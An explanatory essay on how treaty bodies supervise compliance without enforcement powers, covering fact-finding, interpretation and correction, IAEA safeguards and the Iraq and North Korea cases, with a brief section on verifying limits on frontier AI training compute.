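# Treaty supervision without enforcement powers: fact-finding, interpretation and correction, and what they mean for agreements on advanced AI

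## What is treaty supervision?

In treaty supervision, states agree to let outsiders examine whether they are carrying out a treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do this when they check that a country's nuclear material stays in peaceful use, as do the committees that read governments' reports on human rights. Supervision includes finding out what a state did, saying what the treaty requires of it, and bringing a state that has broken the treaty back into compliance. Most supervisory bodies can do little to punish a state that refuses to comply, because of how international law works generally.

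### Consent, and the missing executive

A state takes on a treaty obligation only by consenting to it, whereas domestic law binds people who never agreed to it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, call this need for consent the most basic principle of international law. They point out that even the victors in a war seem to want the loser's signature. After the Gulf War, for example, the UN Security Council insisted that Iraq accept the terms of the ceasefire resolution.

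Supervision also needs consent. When news of chemical attacks in Syria began to spread in 2012 and 2013, the country had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans these weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which supervises the Convention, therefore had no authority to investigate (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025, *Compliance and Enforcement*). Customary law already forbade all states, including non-members, to use chemical weapons, but Syria had not agreed to OPCW investigations. A separate UN investigation confirmed four attacks but did not identify those responsible. Syria joined the Convention later in 2013, under pressure from Russia and the United States.

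States can also withdraw their consent. Lang (1995), in *Compliance with Disarmament Obligations*, notes that a state may do so if it feels its supreme interests are threatened. He finds it curious that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows withdrawal on this ground but does not appoint anyone to check the claim.

The international system has no supreme body with authority to impose sanctions for non-compliance, according to Dunworth (2019) in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction). The Security Council comes closest. It can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, and it can authorise force. But it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and any of its five permanent members can veto the resolution. A veto can also stop fact-finding. In 2017 a Russian veto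 ended the mandate of a joint OPCW-UN team that was set up to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, even though the team had no power to punish anyone.

States sometimes respond to a breach themselves, by taking what lawyers call countermeasures. When France, in the American view, breached an air services agreement, the United States stopped French planes from landing, and a tribunal held that it had done nothing wrong. Dunworth doubts how well countermeasures would suit arms control, since international law forbids some kinds of reprisal outright, and breaking a ban on using a weapon may be one of them. Chayes and Chayes describe military and economic sanctions in general as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy".

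How often do states write punishment into a treaty at all? The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty register and coded what was in them. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, gives these counts:

| Field | Treaties in the sample | With a formal punishment provision |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
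| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) |

Even a third is a generous figure, because a treaty counts as having a punishment provision if its parties may complain formally to the Security Council, where a veto can block the complaint. Monitoring is much more common. *Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos, 2016) reports, for the same project, that 60 percent of the sampled agreements and 89 percent of the disarmament agreements call for some monitoring arrangement.

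States may still expect punishment when a treaty has no clause providing for it, though. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no formal punishment provision, even though the temptation to cheat on it is large and the damage from cheating could be enormous. Koremenos argues that in cases like this states leave punishment out on purpose, to keep their freedom of action, while everyone understands that it may come. An unwritten understanding is hard to confirm, but her argument is a reason not to assume that a breach has no consequences just because the supervisory body has no power to impose them.

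### The vocabulary

Diplomats and lawyers use half a dozen overlapping terms for checking on states. Lang, a law professor who was also Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, distinguished between them in his article.

In Lang's account, supervision implies that states have agreed to let other states or an international organisation examine their conduct under a treaty. Monitoring is a more technical term for collecting data and screening the reports that states submit. An inspection uses people or instruments to examine what happens in a state's territory. Lang includes remote sensing, so a satellite pass can count as an inspection even though nobody has crossed a border.

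Disarmament negotiators use "verification" to mean checking facts from outside. Lang adds that verification "does not yet envisage the consequences of failure to comply". An inspector who counts a state's tanks and finds forty more than it declared has carried out verification. If anybody then complains, imposes an embargo or leaves the treaty, Lang uses the broader term "compliance-control". He draws the legal boundary of verification a little loosely, since later in the article he also includes legal assessment, which compares the conduct with the rule. He still excludes sanctions and other reactions.

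Dispute settlement, through mediation, arbitration or a court case, is a separate process. Lang wants to keep it apart from verification because the two procedures can interfere with each other or even block each other. For example, state A might suspect state B of cheating and open a formal dispute while state C asks for an international inspection of B. Lawyers had already noticed this danger under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. The two procedures may also reach incompatible conclusions. Verification can end in a judgement that a state complies "more or less", but a claim for compensation requires a breach, so somebody has to decide what degree of non-compliance counts as one.

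Usage varies most for the term "enforcement". Dunworth uses the word for everything from technical and legal assistance to sanctions. She says that when a state lets international officials inspect its prisons, this can be described as the state complying or as the international body enforcing. Other writers use the word only for coercion, which means imposing a penalty or a physical restraint whether or not the state agrees. The narrow sense is better for asking what a body can achieve without enforcement powers, because almost every supervisory body has such powers in Dunworth's sense.

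### Binding force, costs and influence

People who complain that a treaty body "has no teeth" may mean that its findings have no legal force, that it cannot impose consequences for a breach, or that states ignore it. A body can have one of these weaknesses without the others.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, shows that rulings can be legally binding and have a good record of compliance with almost no enforcement. Its judgments bind the parties and can't be appealed, according to the ICJ's *The Court at a glance*, and under Article 94 of the UN Charter every UN member undertakes to comply with the decision in any case to which it is a party. But the Court can't enforce its judgments itself. If a state fails to carry one out, the other party can turn only to the Security Council, as UN News (2024) explains. Nicaragua did so after it won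 a judgment against the United States in 1986, but the United States vetoed the resolution. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) says that the Council has never enforced an ICJ judgment and most likely never will. It describes compliance with the Court's judgments as still strong, though under growing pressure.

The power to impose sanctions is separate from supervision. The Security Council can use it in response to a threat to the peace, even if no treaty has been broken. Some treaty organisations have it on a smaller scale. The IAEA's governing board, for example, can suspend a state's assistance or its membership rights. Lang counts such suspensions as sanctions, along with trade embargoes and the withholding of technology or money that the state used to receive.

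A finding that binds nobody and carries no penalty may also lead other states to act. In 2018 OPCW members voted to set up a team to identify those responsible for confirmed chemical attacks in Syria. By early 2025 the team had named the Syrian government in five cases and the so-called Islamic State in one. The team could not impose penalties, but the member states could. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues describe how these states voted by majority to suspend several of Syria's membership rights, recommend restrictions on trade in listed chemicals with Syria, and bring the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

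It is hard to say how much the findings influenced those votes, since many of those governments had opposed the Assad government for years. A finding's influence also depends on which state it is about. Lang expects powerful states to face milder consequences for violations, which is a reason to doubt that publicity can replace enforcement.

### Who does the supervising

The members of an expert committee serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments. Human rights treaties rely heavily on such committees. States send them reports, and civil society groups send "shadow reports" with their own version of the facts. Lang accepts only conditionally the common assumption that experts judge more impartially than diplomats. He says much depends on who nominates the experts, renews their mandates and pays them, and he trusts them less the more of these roles their own government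 holds.

A technical secretariat is a permanent staff. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat carries out verification and investigations, and the IAEA's Department of Safeguards verifies the use of nuclear material. It also matters who employs the inspectors. After 1991 the Security Council sent a commission of national experts to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. The inspectors of the commission that replaced it in 1999 were UN personnel.

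Many treaties have no inspectorate of their own. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, each member state sent its own inspection teams and evaluated its own data. This required advanced equipment and military expertise, and Lang thought it was unsuitable as a model for a worldwide treaty because many countries could not afford it. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit with five core staff who provide administrative help.

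A political organ is made up of state representatives who vote. The OPCW has an Executive Council of 41 states and a Conference of all parties, and the IAEA has a Board of Governors of 35 states. Technical staff supply findings to these organs, but the states on them decide whether a state has failed to comply. An organ's size and voting rules strongly affect how frank it will be. Lang expects a body open to all parties to water down clear statements with "empty language" and to behave more like a negotiation than a judicial examination. The consultative group under the Conventional Armed Forces treaty worked by consensus, so any party, including the one under suspicion, could block a decision.

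Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each of these organs has a part in handling a suspected violation. A party that suspects another may request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Inspectors from the Secretariat, who have no say in the penalty, then report what they found and how much access and cooperation they got. The Council decides whether there was non-compliance and what to do about it. The Conference can restrict the offender's rights or recommend collective measures, and particularly grave cases can go to the UN.

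The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect the ICJ's fifteen judges for nine-year terms. Here too, the Court needs the consent of the states involved to hear a case. The Marshall Islands filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states over their duty to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament, but only the United Kingdom was both a party to the NPT and subject to the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The case against the United Kingdom still failed, because the Court found no evidence of a dispute between the two countries at the time of filing. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may take a disagreement about its interpretation to the ICJ, but only by mutual consent. Dunworth reported in 2019 that none had ever done so.

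### Frontier AI development

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models, which takes very large numbers of specialised chips. A common measure of its scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of text. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some governments already have institutes that test such models, but rival states also have to worry about cheating. If two states that both feared a race agreed on a limit, each could still gain a military or commercial lead by secretly training past it while the other held back. Koremenos calls this an enforcement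 problem, and game theorists know it as the Prisoners' Dilemma. Neither state has much reason to sign unless it can check on the other, and each will worry about what secrets inspectors might take home.

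## How is supervision divided into functions?

A government that worries about its secrets may still let inspectors in to count things if someone other than the inspectors decides what happens next. To make such a deal, states have to split supervision into separate tasks. Lawyers have proposed several ways to do this under different labels, but most of the tasks fit under three functions: fact-finding, interpretation (which includes applying the treaty to the facts) and correction. Coercive correction is enforcement in the narrow sense, which means imposing a burden or restraint on a state whether or not it agrees.

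### The main schemes

*Supervisory Mechanisms in International Economic Organisations*, a 1984 study by van Dijk, van Hoof and de Vey Mestdagh, examines how economic organisations such as the International Monetary Fund supervise their members. In a review of the same title, Partan (1986) noted that the book gives supervision three functions: review, correction and creation.

Review means establishing what the state did and judging whether the treaty allowed it. Correction means trying to get the state to change its behavior. The creative function is interpretation that adds something to the rule. Treaties contain vague words, and a body that applies them to case after case ends up settling what they mean. Lang describes this function as the "further development of norms". Citing a later article by van Dijk, he says that government representatives may matter more than independent experts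 on a body with this function, presumably because it comes close to making law.

Lang's own scheme sorts powers rather than tasks. He ranked what a supervisory body might do by how far it intrudes into a country's affairs:

1. It reviews governments' reports on the laws they have passed to carry out the treaty.
2. It scrutinises their reports on what they have actually done.
3. It asks questions and requests explanations.
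4. It investigates for itself, which can include on-site inspections.
5. It gives the government its findings and recommendations in confidence.
6. It makes its findings and recommendations public.
7. It decides on sanctions, or proposes them to a higher political organ such as the Security Council.

The order is debatable. Many governments would rather receive a confidential letter than a team of inspectors, yet the letter ranks as more intrusive.

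*Compliance Control in International Environmental Law* (Lang, 1996) lists the functions of supervision as collecting data, reviewing, investigating, recommending and taking measures, which include help as well as punishment. According to Lang, a secretariat can collect the data, independent experts can review, investigate and recommend, and a political body often keeps the decision on measures for itself.

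Marauhn (1996), in *Towards a Procedural Law of Compliance Control in International Environmental Relations*, divides the procedure into successive stages. Someone starts it, and the treaty or one of its organs determines what it covers. The organs then ascertain the facts, evaluate them and choose a reaction. Marauhn divides the evaluation into two parts. The organs decide whether something happened (factual evaluation) and apply the law to the facts to decide whether the state complied (legal evaluation).

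In *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions* (2008), Röben defines enforcement as public action aimed at "preventing or responding to the violation of a norm". He distinguishes it from compliance control, which is the coordinating, negotiating and assisting that treaty bodies do to help states comply. In his account, an enforcing institution clarifies the law, determines that a state has not complied, decides on the consequences, applies that decision and follows it up.

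His list of enforcement mechanisms doesn't keep to this separation, though. It includes persuasion, incentives, legal sanctions, force and court-like dispute settlement, and he counts "compliance control regimes" that offer states technical and financial help among the incentives. His legal sanctions, which worsen a state's legal position in response to something it did, come closer to coercive correction. For example, under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, a compliance body could respond to a missed target by raising the state's reduction obligation for the next period by up to a third, without the state's agreement.

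| Scheme | Fact-finding | Interpretation | Correction by agreement | Coercive correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dijk, van Hoof and de Vey Mestdagh | Review (the facts) | Review (the legal appraisal); creative function | Correction | Correction |
| Lang, ladder of powers | Reading reports, asking questions, investigating | Findings | Recommendations | Sanctions |
| Lang, five functions | Collecting data, investigating, part of reviewing | Part of reviewing | Recommending; measures of assistance | Measures that punish |
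| Marauhn, procedural steps | Ascertaining facts; factual evaluation | Settling the scope; legal evaluation | Remedial reactions | Punitive reactions |
| Röben, steps and mechanisms | No separate step | Clarifying the law; determining non-compliance | Persuasion; positive incentives | Legal sanctions; force |

All of these classifications include reactions, and most include fact-finding. Interpretation is harder to find because it is usually part of a broader task such as "review" or "evaluation". This can cause trouble when states draft a treaty, because telling a body to "review" reports does not settle whether it may declare a breach.

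### One case from report to reaction

Suppose a treaty is phasing out a chemical used in refrigerators. It allows one country to import 100 tonnes this year, and the country reports importing 130. Like the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the treaty has a secretariat, a small committee of member states and a meeting of all the members.

The secretariat does fact-finding when it receives and checks the country's report. It relies on the country's duty to report, and it may need to send reminders. According to Marauhn, the ozone secretariat had to ask governments for their first figures, and the committee excused late data for 1989 because the secretariat had not asked in time.

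Somebody then has to open a case. This step is separate from fact-finding, interpretation and correction, but the case can't proceed without it. It requires only the right to put the matter on the committee's agenda. Under the ozone treaty, the secretariat, the country itself and any other member with corroborating information have that right. Governments are reluctant to comment on each other's performance, so if only other governments could open a case, the committee might never consider the figure of 130 tonnes.

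Next the committee checks the number, which is fact-finding again. It needs the power to question the country and to use other sources, such as exporters' shipping records. It would need a right of inspection or, as in the ozone treaty, an invitation from the country to look inside warehouses. Suppose the checks confirm the figure.

The country now makes two arguments. It says that 20 of the tonnes were recycled material, which in its view the treaty doesn't limit. It also says that another 15 tonnes count towards the previous year, because it ordered them then. No inspection can settle either point. They are questions of interpretation, and whoever answers them needs authority to say what the treaty means. The answers make a large difference:

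- If the country loses both arguments, it is 30 tonnes over its limit.
- If it wins only on the date of the order, it is 15 tonnes over.
- If it wins only on recycling, it is 10 tonnes over.
- If it wins both, it imported 95 tonnes and has kept the treaty.

The argument about dates is less far-fetched than it may sound. Marauhn mentions real uncertainty over what the Montreal Protocol meant by a "year".

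If the committee accepts the argument about recycling and rejects the one about dates, it can say that the country exceeded its limit by 10 tonnes. This is a compliance finding, which combines the facts with an interpretation. The committee needs a mandate to make one, and even then its view may only be advisory. In the ozone procedure, the country may join the committee's discussion but not help draft its recommendations, and a meeting of all the treaty's members makes the final decision.

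The last function is correction. If the country's customs service has no way of tracking the chemical, for example, the meeting can ask for a plan and pay for training, provided it has the money and the country cooperates. If the country keeps importing too much, the meeting might suspend the country's right to trade in the chemical with other members. This is coercive correction, and the meeting can use it only if the members have given it that power. A body without enforcement powers can only ask for the plan and support the training, or publish what it found and leave further action to others.

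### Why give the tasks to different organs?

A single organ could do all of this, but one reason to split the work is impartiality. A diplomat who will later vote on sanctions against an ally has more motive to doubt the import figures than a technician with no vote. Lang adds that experts' work becomes more complicated once they go beyond fact-finding to give advice or decide on recommendations.

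Another reason, Marauhn argues, is that the other organs can trace cases more carefully and be more specific about individual countries if a political body makes the final decision on whether there was a breach and how to react. An official can more easily be blunt when a report doesn't automatically trigger a penalty. The ozone committee did become blunter over time, first discussing missing data in very general terms and later naming countries. But Marauhn doesn't show that the split caused this change, and the committee's small size may also have helped.

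Splitting the work may also improve access, which depends on the state's consent. A government has less to fear from a visitor who can't penalise it, so it may show that visitor more. Members of CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, were reluctant to let its secretariat act on the information it obtained. After a dispute over the secretariat's staffing, Marauhn expected members to "draw a sharp line" between obtaining information and taking decisions. This is good evidence that governments want the two kept separate, but it doesn't show that they share more information in return.

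Governments also have a strong claim to vote on an embargo, because they have to carry it out, bear its costs and defend it at home. An inspector who ordered one would be using power over a sovereign state without answering to any electorate.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has divided supervision between independent experts and political bodies for decades. By 1926 its annual conference could no longer examine all the reports that governments had to submit, so the ILO's governing body set up an independent Committee of Experts and a separate committee of the conference to deal with them. According to *The ILO System of Supervision and Compliance Control* (Romano, 1996), the experts handle most questions about whether states apply the standards. The political bodies concentrate on the more difficult and delicate cases, which they often send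 back to the experts for further monitoring.

Romano thinks the ILO's system owes much of its success to this division. But workers' and employers' representatives sit beside governments in the ILO, and he says supervision would be significantly less effective without them. Few other treaties have anything similar, so it is hard to know how much a division of labour would achieve on its own.

### What the split costs

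Each handover takes time. Romano concedes that the ILO's procedures generally can't resolve major cases of non-compliance quickly. He warns that this delay may be a problem for environmental treaties, because the damage accumulates while the procedure runs. Delay would be a bigger problem in a field where a state could gain a lasting advantage within months.

The political body may also fail to agree. A group of legal experts listed seven kinds of non-compliance with the Montreal Protocol, among them failing to report data and failing to pay financial contributions. The members never adopted the list, according to Marauhn, because they could not agree on whether the contributions were voluntary or how far the decisions of their own meeting were binding.

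Sometimes the organ that receives the facts does little with them. Under CITES, the secretariat studies members' reports and tells a country about problems, and the conference of members may then make "whatever recommendations it deems appropriate". Marauhn agrees with an earlier writer who called this provision toothless, but Röben points out that a standing committee under CITES can restrict a member's right to trade in certain species.

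A strict split would also stop supervisors from using one function to help another. The ozone treaty's organs work closely together, and Mauritania once faced losing its financial support unless it submitted data showing that it qualified as a developing country. A fact-finding body with no connection to the funding could not have made that threat credible.

### Can the functions really be separated?

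The refrigerant case was straightforward because the treaty counted tonnes of imports. But someone first had to choose to count imports, and that choice reflected a view of what the rule was for. The Montreal Protocol is meant to limit emissions of substances that damage the ozone layer, but its limits apply to consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Marauhn explains that the negotiators chose this measure partly because a few producers are easier to monitor than thousands of consumers. So the available means of fact-finding helped to shape the rule. Where negotiators haven't settled what to measure, inspectors have to choose, and their choice is partly an interpretation of the rule.

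Even a treaty's wording can combine fact-finding and legal evaluation. CITES requires its secretariat to contact a country when it is satisfied that the treaty's provisions "are not being effectively implemented". Officials could hardly be satisfied of this without judging compliance. Marauhn reads the clause as calling for both factual and legal evaluation, but adds that lawyers can still dispute whether the secretariat should pass on its own conclusion or only the information it received.

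The distinction between a finding and a penalty is also unclear. Röben says an institution can make a state lose prestige by publishing its findings, and that a finding of violation will often be enough to enforce the obligation. He treats this as obvious and gives no count of how often it happens. Lang likewise describes publicity as pressure that can shame states into compliance. Read literally, the definition of coercive correction could cover an unwelcome report, because publication may impose a loss that the state never accepted.

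Publishing a finding is different from imposing a sanction. A body that suspends a country's trading rights chooses the penalty and its size, but the consequences for the state of a published finding depend on how voters, investors and other governments react, and there may be none. A body that decides whether and when to publish still has some power over the state.

Fact-finding can also be a way to apply pressure. Marauhn notes that if a government doesn't send its data on time, a treaty organ can threaten to rely on estimates or unofficial information instead. This gives the government a reason to report if it expects the estimate to be unflattering.

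A critic could conclude from these examples that the functions cannot be separated. Inspectors have to interpret the rule to some extent before they know what to look for, and their findings start to correct the state's behaviour before anybody votes on a response. Lang partly agrees and warns against treating the powers on his ladder as totally separate.

States can still assign the functions to different organs, even if they overlap. A laboratory technician who tests a driver's blood knows the legal limit for alcohol, and the result may have serious consequences for the driver, but only a court can convict. Similarly, an expert committee can consider the law while it examines the facts, as long as another organ makes the final decision on whether there was a breach and what to do about it.

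How much this protects a state depends on the rule. If a committee reports 130 tonnes against a limit of 100 and nobody disputes what counts toward the limit, the political body has little to decide except how to react. But Marauhn says such easy comparisons between commitments and data are an exception. Many duties in the 1992 UN climate convention were worded so loosely that even a complete set of facts could leave open whether a country had complied.

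## What can be found out without power to compel access?

Checking nuclear material is one of the easier kinds of supervision, because inspectors can often compare a weight with an entry in a ledger. States that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons promised to keep their nuclear material out of weapons, and the IAEA can count and weigh that material. But it can't force its way into a building. Its inspectors work under an agreement with each state, and the IAEA's model agreement requires the state's consent to each inspector. If a state keeps rejecting proposed inspectors, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors but can't send the inspectors without the state's consent.

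A state gives most of its consent years in advance, when it signs the agreement. If it later wants to hide something at a site on the inspectors' list, it has to deceive them or obstruct inspections it has already accepted. Hiding something may be easier at a site it never declared.

### How the IAEA checks a declaration

A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material. The state's initial report, which declares this material, is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also describes the design of each facility, and inspectors check that the building matches the description. After that, the state reports every change in its stocks.

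The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the amounts of nuclear material inspectors try to detect. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had everything else ready. The shorter this time, the sooner inspectors need to notice that material is missing.

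| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound; 1–3 months in used reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
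| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

From time to time the operator of each facility takes stock, and inspectors verify the result. They then look at the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If the operator can find only 88 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg.

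The MUF should be zero in a store of separate, countable items, but it almost never is in a plant that dissolves and processes material in bulk, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1 percent at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, the typical error is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Analysts who accept a false alarm in 1 percent of cases would react only to a MUF of about 19 kg or more. If somebody had taken 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 9 percent.

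Bookkeeping alone isn't enough at a large plant, so the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and its own samples. These also make other kinds of cheating harder. If an operator removes material and falsifies the books, the books will balance, and inspectors can discover the loss only by measuring what is in the containers. An operator might also borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, which the IAEA can counter by inspecting both plants at the same time.

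Routine inspections have limits that the state accepted in advance. Inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a facility. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere, although some visits may be unannounced. Operators of fuel fabrication plants may send their production data to a secure electronic mailbox, perhaps daily, before they know whether an inspection is coming. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random date and compare the data with what is there, when it is too late for the operator to adjust the figures to suit the visit.

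### The odds of a random inspection

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so they check a random sample. Suppose there are N sites, d of them are in violation, and inspectors visit n. The probability that they visit at least one site in violation is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that they miss every violation.

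If 2 of 100 sites are in violation and inspectors visit 20, they miss both violations when both are among the 80 sites they don't visit. The probability of that is 80/100 × 79/99, or about 64 percent, so they have a 36 percent chance of catching at least one. With 50 inspections, the probability of missing both is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25 percent, and the chance of detection rises to 75 percent.

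| Sites inspected, out of 100 | Chance of detection if 1 is in violation | Chance of detection if 2 are in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 36% |
| 50 | 50% | 75% |
| 69 | 69% | 91% |

IAEA inspectors use an approximation of the same formula to decide how many containers to measure. They work out D, the smallest number of containers a cheat would have to empty to get a given amount of material. The sample size is N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the total number of containers and β is the accepted probability of missing the loss. If a store has 100 containers with 4 kg of plutonium each, a cheat needs to empty two to get 8 kg, so a 90 percent chance of detection requires 69 measurements. The IAEA commonly plans for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detection.

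These are the odds of visiting a site in violation, and inspectors may still fail to recognise the violation. If they recognise one four times in five, the 36 percent falls to about 30 percent. If inspectors draw a fresh random sample of 20 sites every year and the same two sites stay in violation, the chance of visiting at least one of them within three years is about 74 percent.

The formula also assumes that the sites in violation are on the inspectors' list. If a state has left them off its declaration, inspectors will find no violations even if they visit all 100 declared sites.

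### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and the IAEA inspected the facilities it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors working under the Security Council's ceasefire terms found a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had hidden from the IAEA. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, explain that IAEA safeguards did not include searches of undeclared sites. Iraq acquired and stored some 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium, equal to forty significant quantities if it was natural uranium.

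The IAEA had partly imposed this limit on itself. Most people involved believed its agreements allowed it to verify only what a state had declared. After Iraq, the Board of Governors reexamined the standard agreement and concluded that the IAEA already had the right and the duty to verify that a declaration was complete as well as correct.

Inspectors can make little use of a right to look for undeclared sites if they don't know where to look. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, argued that member states should give the agency all their relevant information, including sensitive satellite intelligence. He did not get the new unit he wanted for this purpose, but according to Dorn and Scott, the United States began to share more.

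Governments choose what intelligence to share, and that intelligence can be wrong. The United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq in 2003 over allegations that it still had weapons of mass destruction, as Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues recount, and no stockpiles turned up. The IAEA says it reviews all outside information, and that most of what it uses comes from states' own reports and its own work.

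Iraq is strong evidence that inspectors who depend on consent can miss a large programme. It is weaker evidence about whether such inspectors could have found the programme with better information, because the inspectors who did find it were backed by a military victory.

### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA had a chance to do better in North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK). The country's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992 and it submitted its initial report on 4 May, according to a 1993 IAEA document. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium that North Korea had declared and of the waste left over from separating it. The two should have matched because they came from the same fuel, but they didn't. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says the analysis suggested that there was undeclared plutonium.

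Around the same time, the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that were missing from the initial report. Both looked like nuclear waste storage sites, and somebody had planted trees to disguise them. Samples of any waste inside could have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had really separated.

IAEA officials had already seen one building in September 1992, at the invitation of the North Korean minister of atomic energy. When Blix met the minister that winter, he asked for officials to visit the building again and take samples, and for access to the site that had been "covered and landscaped". By Blix's account, published by the IAEA, the North Koreans replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal".

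On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. This procedure lets the IAEA ask for access beyond the agreed strategic points when the information it has from a state is inadequate. According to a United Nations document on the case, North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but would not open the two sites, which it described as military installations.

The Board endorsed the request later that month, after seeing the satellite images. A participant, in a recollection recorded by PNNL, a US government laboratory, described this briefing as the first of its kind in the agency's history. North Korea still refused, and on 1 April the Board concluded that the country was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

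Under the model agreement, the IAEA and the state must consult before a special inspection, and inspectors may then obtain the extra access only "in agreement with the State". The IAEA could request access, explain its reasons and make a refusal public.

Even so, within a year of the agreement taking effect, IAEA inspectors who could go only where North Korea let them had good evidence that its declaration was wrong. The evidence came partly from their own samples, so their conclusion did not depend on trusting American satellites. They could not establish how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, which mattered most for judging whether North Korea could build a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's tasks.

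### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to improve its ability to find undeclared activities. It could take some of the new measures under its existing agreements. Others needed new consent from states, so the agency drew up the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state can choose to accept.

A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its manufacture of nuclear-related equipment and its exports of certain goods, as well as its nuclear material. A secret enrichment plant needs equipment and trained people as well as uranium, so the wider declaration gives analysts more places to look for contradictions.

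Inspectors also get "complementary access" to more locations, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. They may wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, which can analyse individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. These particles can reveal undeclared work with nuclear material, even if the material is gone.

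The Protocol also bars the IAEA from checking the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it can seek access to many places only to resolve a specific question or inconsistency. A state that can't provide access to some of these places must try to satisfy the inspectors by other means, such as access to a place next door. A state may also ask for "managed access", which lets it protect secrets as long as the inspectors can still settle their question.

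According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force also had an Additional Protocol by 30 June 2025. Having a Protocol affects what the agency is prepared to conclude. For 2024, the IAEA reported that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about declared material.

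The stronger conclusion means that the IAEA evaluated all the information it had and found no indication of diversion or undeclared activities. The more likely the agency would have been to detect either, the more reassuring this finding is. Accepting the Protocol is also voluntary. A government planning a secret programme has a reason to stay out, though doing so may attract attention.

### Evidence from outside the country

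Other countries can gather some evidence about a state's activities without its permission, but how much depends on the activity. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, discusses a comparison by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognize, so satellites can count them. A fermenter looks the same from above whether it is making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors have to go inside to find out which, and they may learn commercial secrets in the process.

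Nuclear explosions are easier to detect from a distance. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans them everywhere, but it is not in force because some states whose ratification it requires have not ratified. Its signatories still set up an interim organisation that runs an extensive network of seismic and other monitoring stations.

North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, announced its third nuclear test on 12 February 2013. The organisation measured a tremor of about magnitude 5.0 near the Punggye-ri test site, according to a chronology by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The measurement narrowed the location to two of the site's three tunnels. The organisation did not need North Korea's permission, because the shock travelled through the ground to stations in countries that had agreed to host them.

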